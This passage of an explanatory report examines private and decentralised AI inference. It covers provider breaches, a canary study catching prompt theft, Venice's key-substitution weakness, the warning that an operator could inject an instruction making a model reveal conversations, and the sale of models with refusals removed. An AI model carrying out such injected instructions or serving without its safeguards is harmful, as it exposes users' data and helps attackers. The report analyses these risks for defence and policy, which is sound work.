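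NEAR AI blames SGLang in its report, but Miller found that the company had also made two mistakes. It never set the password meant to protect SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its own proxy, the program that passes requests to SGLang, let an outside request reach those functions. A password might have stopped the intruder despite the SGLang flaw.

Miller puts the intrusion between 6 and 8 November, while NEAR AI mentions only the 8th as a day when requests were visible. This leaves it unclear whether the employment contract would have been visible if it was sent on the 7th. *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that NEAR AI told users they didn't need to do anything if they hadn't heard from it, but didn't say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. NEAR AI also hadn't said whether the server handled chats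 from Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser.

The Phala break-in, discovered through Dragos's fake credentials, was simpler in that it happened because the developer mode bypassed the server's protection. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, says the intruder also had to get into the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

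*Is private inference real yet?*, Miller's public registry of these services, had already shown in May that all of Phala's own models ran on a developer version of the system software that let the operator log in. It isn't clear that this was the fault behind the November theft.

Phala had also had trouble in June, when an attacker used a bug in its management system to change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says that the company undid every unauthorised change, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. The incident exposed secrets, although Phala maintains that the hardware protection and the certificates were unaffected. Both can be true, because the chip doesn't check which customer is allowed to change a machine's settings.

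Venice, which resells other companies' protected services, has a weakness in the encryption between the user and the protected machine. A researcher known as KTibow reported that the key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, through Venice's server. Miller explains that an insider at Venice, or someone who had broken into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers without access to the protected machine. The report doesn't show that anyone has done this.

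Even well-funded systems commonly have flaws like these. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found in a service built on AMD's and NVIDIA's protected hardware. Eight might have let an attacker bypass the service's privacy guarantees. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had hired professionals to look for such problems and could fix what they found.

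A user who hears that someone has "broken" protected hardware needs to know which part failed, because that determines whether the certificate would have shown a problem and how quickly anyone can repair the damage.

| What failed | Example | Would the certificate have warned the user? | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | TEE.fail, DDRop | No, because an attacker can make a false one look genuine | The chip maker, perhaps only in new hardware |
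| The code inside | NEAR AI | No, because the flawed program was the published one | The program's developers and the service, with an update |
| The deployment | Phala in November | Possibly, if the client rejected developer versions | The service, by using the right settings |

The November break-ins exposed people's prompts, but they are no reason to prefer an ordinary server. Either intruder could have done the same on an unprotected machine, where the owner could also have read everything. Code and settings should improve as services fix their mistakes. The physical attacks are the more serious obstacle for an open network, because operators have physical access to their own machines and an update to SGLang can't change that.

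For a contract that must stay secret, a protected machine in a well-guarded data centre is a much better choice than one in a stranger's home, and either is better than a chain of ordinary computers that each run part of the model. Users can avoid all three by running the model on their own equipment. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. A BeeNet worker would have to generate 124 billion output tokens to earn that much. Dragos thinks that for most teams, only the most sensitive work justifies the expense.

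## Is a service safer, or only harder to examine, when users cannot see who runs it?

Most people who send an employment contract to an AI service never find out whose computer summarised it. Whether this protects them depends on what the service hides and from whom. It can hide the user from the node, so the machine's owner doesn't know who sent the contract. It can hide the node from the user, who sees only the name of a router or an app. Or it can hide the whole route, so that not even an auditor can list every company and machine that handled the text.

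There are good reasons to keep users and operators from learning about each other, but hiding the route from an auditor is much harder to justify. Resellers do have a commercial motive to hide their suppliers, because a customer who learns a supplier's name can buy directly and avoid the reseller's markup.

### Hiding the user from the machine

Suppose a rival employer wants to read one executive's contract and has secretly taken over 10 of a service's 1,000 machines. If the router receives each sender's identity, an accomplice at the router can steer the executive's requests to one of the ten. If the sender's identity is hidden and the router picks machines at random, each request has only a 1% chance of reaching one of them. To have an even chance of seeing a given request, the rival would have to take over 500 machines, which somebody would probably notice.

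Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024, with this in mind. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple calls the goal *non-targetability*, meaning that an attacker can't go after one user's data without trying to break into the system as a whole. If the contract came from an iPhone, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The phone obtains a single-use pass through a *blind signature*. Apple signs the pass without seeing it, so the pass later shows that a genuine device sent the request, but not which one.
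2. A relay run by another company forwards the encrypted request and hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. A load balancer, which has no information about the user, offers the phone a small group of machines.
4. The phone checks each machine's certificate against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only those machines can read it.

An intruder who controls one machine can read only a small share of all requests and can't choose whose they are. The user doesn't know which machine wrote the summary either, but the phone refuses any machine whose software isn't in the log. Apple runs all the machines, so this is not an open network. An open network could copy much of the design if its operators had protected hardware, though they would still have physical access to it.

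The protection weakens as the executive sends more requests. If the executive sends 100 to the service with 10 compromised machines, there is a 63% chance that at least one reaches a compromised machine (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An employment contract names the people who signed it, so a thief who gets the text can identify them without an internet address, and a thief who is collecting passwords doesn't need to know who sent the request.

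### Hiding the machine from the user

OpenRouter sends requests to 131 providers. A customer who spent 15 minutes on each provider's privacy policy would need about 33 hours, and would have to start again when the policies changed. A router can examine the providers once for all its customers, and cut off an unsafe one for everybody at the same time. Secrecy can also protect operators from bribery and government pressure, because outsiders can't tell which home PC will receive a contract.

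Customers benefit from this only if whoever chooses for them chooses carefully. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, OpenRouter's programming interface by default allows providers that may store data. Customers can exclude those providers, or restrict a request to *endpoints* (a provider's entry points for individual models) that promise zero data retention. Switching off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that store them. So a customer who leaves the security choices to OpenRouter may end up with a provider that stores the contract.

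Anonymity also helps impostors. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and six days passed before Z.ai claimed it as its own. The security company Netcraft found that strangers quickly set up websites that offered chats with the model and could pass for the developer's own. These sites had no apparent link to Z.ai. Users had no official site to compare them with, and anyone who pasted in a contract, for example, gave it to whoever ran the site.

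### Bait in two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment on what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security. From July to November, the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained *canaries*, which are unique fake secrets.

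Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the canaries included passwords, server names, web links and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked but led to empty accounts, so the team could watch what a thief tried without losing anything. Each secret existed only in its prompt, so if anyone used it, a person or a program had read that prompt.

The team found intruders inside at least three providers. In the largest theft, an intruder copied every request the team sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained about 200 AWS keys, each sent only once. The Hacker News reports that some of the keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The intruder was therefore probably copying traffic as it reached the provider, and inspecting only the model servers would not have revealed the theft.

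The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, since secrets from both were used on the same rented server. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

At the two providers with smaller thefts, some of the stolen requests specified zero data retention. That setting doesn't help when an attacker is already inside, as Moore noted, because the attacker can copy a prompt when it arrives.

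Other people read prompts without breaking in. One of the marketplace sellers who logged requests used a Mac on a home connection in France. This seller took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in by hand and tested several of the AWS keys.

One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a separate router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. A marketplace seller could therefore have read a contract from a customer who had decided never to use the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped this forwarding.

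Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. Some may have been harmless parts of known companies' networks, but a customer would have no way to tell.

The team also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If that seller charges for each input token, a 250-token question costs five times what it should. Hidden text can also change the answer.

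### Links that MiniMax opened

The clearest case of ignored privacy settings involved a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name. Between July and October, a program fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to the lab's models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. It also fetched links from prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models, so those companies must have been passing prompts back to the lab.

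OpenRouter identified the lab as MiniMax in emails it began sending to paying customers on 21 November. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that each email listed how many requests the customer had sent to MiniMax's models and which companies had carried them. Three resellers, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, had told OpenRouter that they forwarded such requests to MiniMax. On 26 November, Reuters publicly named MiniMax as the lab in the Dragos study (Le Monde Informatique, *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données*, 2026).

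In an explanation published two days earlier, MiniMax said that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. These included links from requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and had deleted the links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

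Some of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenRouter said in its emails that nobody had used the AWS keys in these prompts, whereas a thief would probably have tried them. When the same resellers handled other companies' models, nobody opened the links, with one exception. This points to MiniMax rather than the resellers.

The delay is more puzzling because, according to the emails, the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after each request, too late to block a dangerous link before the model answered. A system that scans stored logs in batches could explain this, but it would need a stored copy of at least the links. MiniMax had given StreamLake a slightly different account, in which content moderation was switched on until 22 October.

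Someone posted one of the secret links on Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt.

Another possibility is that employees investigating Dragos's complaint searched MiniMax's log for those eight characters, found the full link and shared it with colleagues. That would be less worrying than a leak to strangers, but MiniMax would still have kept part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

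MiniMax's explanation may not cover everything. Software on another company's cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts, but only for MiniMax's models. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that these attempts came after the link-fetching stopped on 22 October. MiniMax did not comment on them or on the Feishu incident.

Dragos saw some similar behaviour in the United States, where one large provider was still fetching a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

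### What OpenRouter did

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. Some of the 125 lost that status only as a precaution, as Constantin explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026). Their owners must now pass checks before OpenRouter restores it.

The three providers OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found intruders in. Neither company has published names. Miller, citing a post on X, reports that OpenRouter apparently removed Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. If so, OpenRouter may have removed Atlas Cloud for forwarding requests to MiniMax, not because of a break-in. Atlas Cloud has since stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they sent to three of MiniMax's models through its platform as exposed.

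The episode gives some support for letting a router choose the provider. OpenRouter moved every customer away from the three providers, including customers who had never heard of them. In an open network without a central gateway, members would each have had to learn of the problem and react on their own.

OpenRouter acted on evidence from outsiders, and by then at least one theft had been going on for months. Phala's traffic from OpenRouter stopped after 11 November, 11 days before the public announcement.

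### What the bait can't catch

Even with two million prompts, the Dragos study cannot show how often AI services leak, because the team chose where to send the prompts and how many to send to each service. A thousand stolen prompts from one provider are evidence of only one break-in.

The study probably misses many leaks, because a canary reveals a reader only if they use it. It detected the French seller because they tried the passwords. A competitor who read the employment contract to learn the executive's salary would have no reason to log in to anything.

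However, an opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. If MiniMax's explanation is right, most of the openings came from a security program. That would still break a promise of zero data retention, since a link can be secret, but it would be less serious than a thief reading the contract.

Finding out who was responsible can also be difficult. A unique secret identifies the request it came from, but that request may have passed through five companies. The team could sometimes narrow down who was responsible by sending similar prompts along different routes, as it did with MiniMax's resellers, but it could not do so for several hundred unidentified systems.

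Most of the services were ordinary companies or people reselling access, so the results don't show whether operators on an open network read more or fewer prompts. They do show that customers who think they are dealing with a company can still end up with an anonymous stranger, which users of an open network are at least told to expect.

### Public code and the people who read it

The operator's identity should matter less when the hardware is protected and the code is public, as long as someone inspects the code carefully and the provider fixes the problems they find.

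Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, a 2025 review by the security firm zkSecurity of dstack, which all three use. Miller knows of no private-inference provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in this software (a *bug bounty*). By comparison, the professional audit of WhatsApp's private AI service found 28 problems.

Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and some of it is impressive. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions had no password. In September they noted that only NEAR AI's own proxy kept outside requests from reaching those functions, and in November an intruder got through.

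By teemoon's own account, its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" steps that the intruder used. They had not found the flaw in the proxy or noticed that one of the functions could run an outsider's code. Even so, an unprotected administrative function is a good reason to set a password, whether or not anyone has found a way to reach it, and NEAR AI could have set one in August.

Phala had even clearer warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through software in a developer mode. Inspection let outsiders see the problem, but they had no power to make Phala correct it.

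The flaw in Venice's encryption went unnoticed for longer. Venice could read the protected machine's answers by changing the key the machine used to encrypt them. The weakness came from a message format that NEAR AI had designed and Phala had kept for older software. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had covered the relevant code without finding the flaw. KTibow, who writes about which companies serve the models that others resell, reported it in November.

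If each of the four reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing the flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). They may have been unlucky, but it seems more likely that the flaw was hard to spot or that they were all looking for the same kinds of problem. Both are common in security reviews. A volunteer who carefully checks what happens inside the protected machine can easily pay less attention to a small piece of data sent outside the encryption.

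KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction that made the model reveal the conversation. Even with a genuine certificate and an encrypted prompt, the person with the employment contract could therefore still have been trusting Venice not to do this.

KTibow could find the flaw because the design was open to inspection, and Venice's customers now know about it. If Venice had published nothing, the flaw might have lasted for years, so this case doesn't support keeping code secret. But customers shouldn't assume that someone competent has checked a design just because anyone can.

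### Making a route easier to examine

Four remedies would help, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| What went wrong | Named companies on the route | Signed record of each hop | Continuous canaries | Paid audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies prompts at a provider | No help | No help | Exposes the theft if the thief uses the secrets | May find the weakness first |
| A seller logs prompts | Warns the customer that a reseller is involved | Shows which seller received the prompt | Exposes the seller if they use the secrets | Unlikely to reach a seller at home |
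| A router forwards prompts secretly | No help if the router lies | No help if the router hides the extra hop | Can expose it, as in the French case | Can expose it, with access to network records |
| A seller adds hidden text | No help | Exposes the change | No help | May find it |
| An app encrypts answers badly | No help | No help | No help until someone exploits the flaw | May find it |

Each company could publish a list of its *subprocessors*, the other businesses that handle customer data for it. MiniMax had no such list when *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) reviewed the company in March.

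Dragos advises customers to choose the provider behind the router themselves, and to check that their privacy settings change where requests go. This helps, but one provider's name doesn't identify every company a request may pass through. A customer who picked Atlas Cloud because it is American could still have sent the contract to MiniMax in Shanghai.

A list of companies doesn't have to reveal which machine handles each request, so it is compatible with a design like Apple's. Publishing the list would cost very little. A dishonest company can leave a name out, but publishing a false statement is riskier for a business than staying silent.

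A signed record of each hop would make a false list easier to expose. Each company that receives the contract would sign a receipt with the time, a fingerprint of the text it received, a fingerprint of the text it passed on and the name of the next company. The user's software would compare the first fingerprint with the original contract, then check that the rest match. If a seller added 1,000 tokens, the fingerprints would stop matching at that seller. BeeNet's signed job records and receipts already do part of this for a network with one gateway and one worker.

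If a receipt contains a fingerprint of a short prompt, someone who suspects what the prompt says can fingerprint their guess and see whether the two match. The user's software can prevent this by adding a random number to the text before fingerprinting it, and sharing the number only with companies that need to check the fingerprint.

The bigger weakness is that a company can secretly send the contract to a supplier, collect the answer and sign the receipt as if it had done the work itself. Encryption deals with this better than signatures do. If the user's software encrypts the contract with a key from a protected machine's certificate, an undisclosed middleman can carry the contract but can't read it. The answer needs the same protection, as does anything else that affects who can decrypt it. Venice's design failed here.

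OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continuously. Canaries can only expose an intruder who tries the secrets in them, and the number needed depends on how often the intruder copies requests and tries those secrets. Suppose an intruder copies 1% of a provider's requests and tries the secrets in one out of ten of the copies. Each canary then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the intruder, so OpenRouter would have to send that provider about 3,000 canaries for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. That is a tiny number for a service of OpenRouter's size.

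Timing also matters, because the largest theft Dragos saw happened in short bursts. If an intruder copies everything for six hours in a week, a single canary sent at a random time that week has a 3.6% chance of being copied. If one were sent every hour, about six would be copied.

As with spot checks, the tests work only if providers and thieves can't tell them from real requests. OpenRouter will also need outsiders to keep testing, because a router can't credibly use its own canaries to show that it isn't secretly forwarding traffic. Dragos caught another router secretly forwarding traffic.

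Customers can plant canaries in their own prompts, as Dragos recommends for developers. A fake password in the employment contract would be easy to add, but one canary is unlikely to catch much. A company that sends thousands of prompts a day has a better chance.

NEAR AI, Phala and Venice would all benefit from another audit of dstack, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A router could solve this by requiring an audit before it labels an endpoint private and letting the providers split the cost.

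The auditors should examine how each company sets up and connects its software, as well as the shared base. Even a perfect version of dstack would not have prevented the faults in Phala's developer mode, NEAR AI's missing password or Venice's unprotected key. These set-ups also change often. An audit of NEAR AI's service in July would not have covered any of the dozens of images that followed, so providers would need regular reviews and a public list of the version each review covered.

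A bug bounty would also help because it pays people for finding flaws. The volunteers who missed the Venice flaw would have earned no bounty by looking for another week, and KTibow could have sold the discovery to someone who wanted to read Venice customers' answers.

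## Who can stop misuse, repair a faulty model or answer for harm?

When an operator can't read users' prompts, the privacy that protects an employee's contract also hides a criminal's request for help with a cyberattack. NEAR AI (2026) presents this privacy as a selling point, telling users in the notes to its June release that "Not even we can see" what they were working on. In late October the company also launched models with their refusals removed, for cybersecurity work.

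### What remains when nobody reads the prompts

A company that runs a chatbot on ordinary servers has several chances to stop misuse. The model can refuse a request. If it doesn't, software can flag the conversation, an employee can read it, and the company can close the account. Protected hardware prevents employees from reading the conversation, so the company has much less reason to trust a flag or close an account.

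Refusals still work, because the model has to process a prompt to answer it. A model inside an enclave can refuse to write malware without anyone outside learning of the request. Refusal is therefore one of the few safeguards that don't reduce the user's privacy, yet private services have started to sell models without it.

People who defend computer networks have a decent reason to want models that don't refuse requests. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, argues that refusals slow defenders down during an attack, while the attackers face no such limits. A defender may need to know within minutes what a malicious program does, and a cautious model may decline to discuss it.

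NEAR AI decided to give every customer access to these models. The company summarises *The Right to Run*, a 4 November post by Abhishek Vaidyanathan, as explaining why they "are open to every account, and where we enforce limits instead". Those limits are in its *Cloud Terms of Service*, updated on 29 October (NEAR AI, 2026). Customers need no special approval to use the models NEAR AI hosts itself, but they must be adults, must pay, and must not be on a US government blacklist or in a country under a comprehensive US embargo. The company may ask for proof of identity but doesn't promise to ask everyone. NEAR AI Red, a programme for security teams, offers optional extras and isn't a condition of access.

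NEAR AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still forbids customers to break into computers, spread malware or seek help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the company can suspend anyone who does. NEAR AI now limits what customers may do with the model's answers instead of what the model will answer.

Violations are hard to detect. The February version of the policy mentions automated systems, manual review and outside reports as ways to detect them, but the usage data that NEAR AI collects, such as token counts and login details, excludes prompts and answers. The company might notice an account that suddenly generates 100 million tokens, though a busy law firm could do the same. For requests inside its enclaves, it would probably have to wait for a victim or the police to complain.

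The same version of the policy forbids customers to disable the safety controls in AI systems, although the catalogue offers models whose controls someone has already disabled. NEAR AI has probably revised the policy, because the October terms refer to a permission for authorised security testing that the February version lacks.

On its "Incognito Route", NEAR AI forwards the prompt to another company's closed model under NEAR AI's own account. The other company receives the prompt, so it can refuse or flag it, but it doesn't receive the customer's login. Without NEAR AI's help, it may be able to ban an abusive customer only by cutting off everyone who uses the route. In an ordinary chatbot service, one company has both the prompt and the customer's account.

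### Letting software do the reading

A service could run a filter inside the enclave and let it report only that a request looks dangerous. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works on this principle. If the provider publishes the filter's code, then before sending anything, customers can check what the filter reports.

Nobody can look at a flagged request to check whether the filter was right. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (all invented figures). The service gets 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. On an ordinary server, staff could read the most serious flagged requests before banning anyone, but here they would see only a category and a severity, so they would have to guess whom to ban.

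Repeated flags on one account are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. But a security tester may trigger the filter repeatedly for legitimate reasons, and an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Opening more accounts is easy if the service doesn't ask for a name. NEAR AI, for example, lets customers open an account with a crypto wallet and no email address.

An identity check would therefore do more good for models without refusals than for other models. Most professional defenders work for a company that can vouch for them, so they could pass the check easily, whereas an attacker would have to steal or borrow an identity. The check would also exclude some hobbyists and create a list of names that someone could leak. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for the most capable models, but less so for one that runs on a laptop. NEAR AI leaves the check out. Abliteration, a start-up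 that sells models without refusals, also had no robust identity verification when it launched its service, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. It did offer customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits.

In an open network of home PCs, the owners can read the prompts, but none of them has the job of looking for misuse. If a network spreads 50 requests from one person at random over 1,000 workers, hardly any worker will see more than one. A question about how a hospital stores its passwords may look innocent to a worker who hasn't seen the same person's earlier question about how to get into the hospital's network. BeeNet's gateway sees every job and could link the two requests, but in a network without a gateway, nobody sees all the jobs.

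### Withdrawing a bad version

Suppose thousands of people use version 3 of an open-weight model to summarise contracts, and a researcher finds that it leaves out non-compete clauses. The developer publishes version 3.1, which fixes the fault.

A company that serves the model from its own machines can quickly load the new file everywhere and delete the old one. NEAR AI had repaired the SGLang flaw on all its servers by the day after the intruder could have been watching requests. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening in June, after a government order that followed a tip-off from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest backers, according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026).

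On an open network, the developer of version 3 can take down the original file, but copies remain on other people's disks. If the developer released the model under a licence such as Apache 2.0, as many do, they also can't revoke permission to run it.

BeeNet's gateway could still act quickly by refusing any job whose record carries version 3's fingerprint. Owners would learn of the problem from an announcement, or when their machines stopped earning money. This gives BeeNet something close to a company's power to withdraw a model, which also depends on every request passing through one party.

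Without a gateway, each owner has to hear that the model is faulty, believe it and download the new file. If 1,000 machines hold version 3 and half of the owners who still have it update each week, about 62 machines would still be running the faulty version after four weeks. If the network picked machines at random, about 6% of users would get the bad summaries. If the model were split across chains of eight machines, the same share of old machines would leave about 40% of chains with at least one slice of the old version (1 − 0.9375⁸), unless the software refuses to mix versions.

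Users can protect themselves by asking for version 3.1 by its fingerprint, but a lazy owner might claim to be running it while still running version 3. Tests such as Token-DiFR may struggle to detect this if the repair changed little besides the treatment of non-compete clauses, because the two versions will give almost the same answers to everything else. The checkers would need to send contracts that contain such a clause.

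These problems are solvable because everybody wants the repair. But suppose that version 3 of a model summarises contracts perfectly but also gives accurate help with making a nerve agent, and that version 3.1 refuses to give that help. Anyone who wants the nerve agent will ask for version 3. Workers lose their deposits for returning something other than what the customer ordered, so a worker who supplies version 3 passes every check and keeps the deposit, even though the answer is harmful.

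A network could change its rules and confiscate the deposit of anyone who serves version 3. Someone would then have to decide which models to ban, and many members joined to avoid having anyone in that role. The ban would also be hard to enforce with fingerprints alone, because changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint. Owners who disagreed with the ban could move to another network.

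Companies that distribute models have a milder version of the same problem. In July, Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By November it had removed one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but many of the others remained. An article in The Strategist calls such removals "largely symbolic" because people can share the files through private forums and file-sharing networks. It still recommends making the models harder to get, which is sensible because a small obstacle stops people who aren't very determined.

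The people who used version 3 before the withdrawal also need to know. OpenRouter could email the customers whose prompts had gone to MiniMax, but a service can't email a customer it knows only by a crypto wallet. NEAR AI's terms allow it to notify such customers by posting on its website or showing a message when they next sign in. Someone who used the service once to check a contract, then signed it and never came back, would not hear that the summary had left out a clause.

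### Who the law holds responsible

Laws usually assign duties to people in particular roles, such as those who make a product, sell it or decide how to use it. In an open network, different people fill these roles, and some roles may be unfilled.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most duties on *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The employee with the contract has no duties as a deployer, but a law firm that summarises clients' contracts might. The developer of the open-weight model is a provider, and a company that runs a gateway and sells the service under its own brand probably is too.

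The worker with the gaming PC is harder to classify, because they didn't develop the model, don't choose what people use it for and sell nothing under a brand. If a company runs the gateway, this hardly matters, because a regulator can go to the company. If independent machines find each other without a company in between, the regulator may be left with a developer who no longer controls the model and thousands of people who each did a small part of the work.

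Under the GDPR, the European data-protection law, whoever decides why and how to use personal information is the *controller*, and anyone who handles it on the controller's behalf is a *processor*. A law firm that sends a client's contract to an AI service will normally be the controller, and the service its processor. The firm needs a binding contract with the service. The service needs the firm's permission before it passes the text to another processor, and must hold that processor to the same obligations.

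NEAR AI includes a data-processing agreement in its terms, so a law firm at least has an agreement to sign. A worker known only by a cryptographic key can't readily give the required guarantees, and a network that picks a new worker for every request would need an agreement that covers them all. These problems are probably a bigger obstacle to business use of open networks than the AI Act. If a worker keeps a copy of a contract the firm submitted and uses it for private purposes, the law treats that worker as a controller with full responsibility for the copy, but someone would have to identify the worker before holding them responsible.

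*AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, September 2026) reported that no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. A voluntary scheme from August asks the main developers to have new models checked before release, but it leaves out open-source models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train certain large models.

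That proposal assumes that a company rents out the computers and keeps a list of its customers. A rule aimed at large cloud companies would miss a small group like the one behind the c0mpute demonstration. Broadening the rule to include such groups would also require people with one spare graphics card to keep customer records.

Having no company in charge doesn't always protect a project's members from legal action. The founders of a crypto trading business handed control to an organisation called the Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on decisions. A US financial regulator sued the organisation, delivering the court papers through an online chat box and a discussion forum. Nobody defended it, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled against it. In 2024, however, a US appeals court found that the Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on the self-running programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides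 the origin of crypto payments, because nobody could own or control them.

Neither case was about AI, but they suggest how a court might treat an inference network. A network in which token holders vote on the rules resembles the Ooki DAO, and the voters might be liable together. Code that nobody can change is more like the Tornado Cash programs. Most inference networks have a company, a gateway or a few people with special keys, so a court would probably find someone to hold responsible.

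A named company is easy to sue, but its customers may already have agreed to terms that make a successful lawsuit worth very little. NEAR AI's terms limit what either side can claim to the amount the customer paid, or owed, over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and indirect losses. If an employee who has paid $20 relies on a summary that omits the non-compete clause, takes a job with a competitor and gets sued, they could normally recover at most $20 from NEAR AI. The limit doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, or where the law forbids it.

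A hospital that suffers a cyberattack never accepted those terms. It could sue the attacker, and might try to sue the service whose model the attacker used. To succeed against the service, it would have to show what the model contributed, and a service that stores no prompts can't supply that evidence. NEAR AI's terms also require customers who break the rules to cover the company's resulting losses, but this is worth little if the customer is known only by an anonymous wallet.

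### Could the attacker have used a home computer?

Supporters of open networks can reply that a network adds little danger, because the weights are public and someone who wants to misuse a model can run it at home, with no operator to notice.

For small models this is largely right. Developers can't monitor what people ask a model on their own computer, as Michigan Public notes in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that more than half of the altered models it studied came in a file format designed for home computers. Some versions with 14 billion weights obeyed harmful requests as often as versions with 70 billion. Phala's *Gemma 4 26B A4B Uncensored* (2026) offers a model with 26 billion weights on protected hardware for $0.70 per million output tokens. Rounded to 4 bits each, those weights take up 13 gigabytes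 and fit on a good gaming card. An attacker who owns such a card gains little from Phala except convenience.

However, a small model that never refuses may still give bad advice, while the larger ones are now very capable. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The model that c0mpute ran has 744 billion weights, which even at 4 bits each would take up 372 gigabytes and need sixteen 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Alby's *AI that answers, instead of refusing* advertises access to large models, "the big, capable ones you could never run at home", for cents per request and without an account.

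New models reach this market quickly. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes one that Abliteration, a company based in Palo Alto, launched on 31 August. Abliteration built it from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. Within weeks of that release, customers could buy a version without most of whatever safeguards Z.ai had added to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Abliteration says that it still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm.

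An attacker without sixteen graphics cards could also rent a server and load the altered model onto it.

| | Home computer | Rented server | Company that sells models without refusals | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Whatever fits on the owner's cards | Any open-weight model, if the customer can pay | Whatever the company offers | Whatever a worker holds, or a group of workers can share |
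| What the attacker needs | The cards and some skill | Some skill and an hourly rent | A few cents per request | A small payment per request |
| Who may know the attacker's name | Nobody | The cloud company, usually from the payment | The company, unless it accepts anonymous accounts | Perhaps nobody |
| Who can cut the attacker off | Nobody | The cloud company | The company | The gateway, if there is one |

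An open network saves an attacker from having to set up a rented server, lowers the cost of a single attempt, and may remove the payment record that could identify them. It doesn't give them a better model than they could run on a rented server. These advantages matter most to people with little money or skill, while a determined group with a budget could manage without them. Nobody has measured how many would-be attackers fall between these two groups, so it isn't known how much harm the extra convenience causes.

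Much of this added risk comes from hosting a large model without refusals, regardless of who owns the machines. Abliteration is an ordinary company, and Alby sells through an ordinary website. Most open networks are also currently too slow or too small to be an attacker's first choice.

Decentralisation matters more if the authorities act. If the US government ordered Abliteration to stop, its customers could turn to an open network that already had the model, and no single order would shut that network down. A ban on open-weight models would at least slow the supply of new ones, but according to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban this summer and decided against it. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) argues that openly shared technology is secure and good for the economy.

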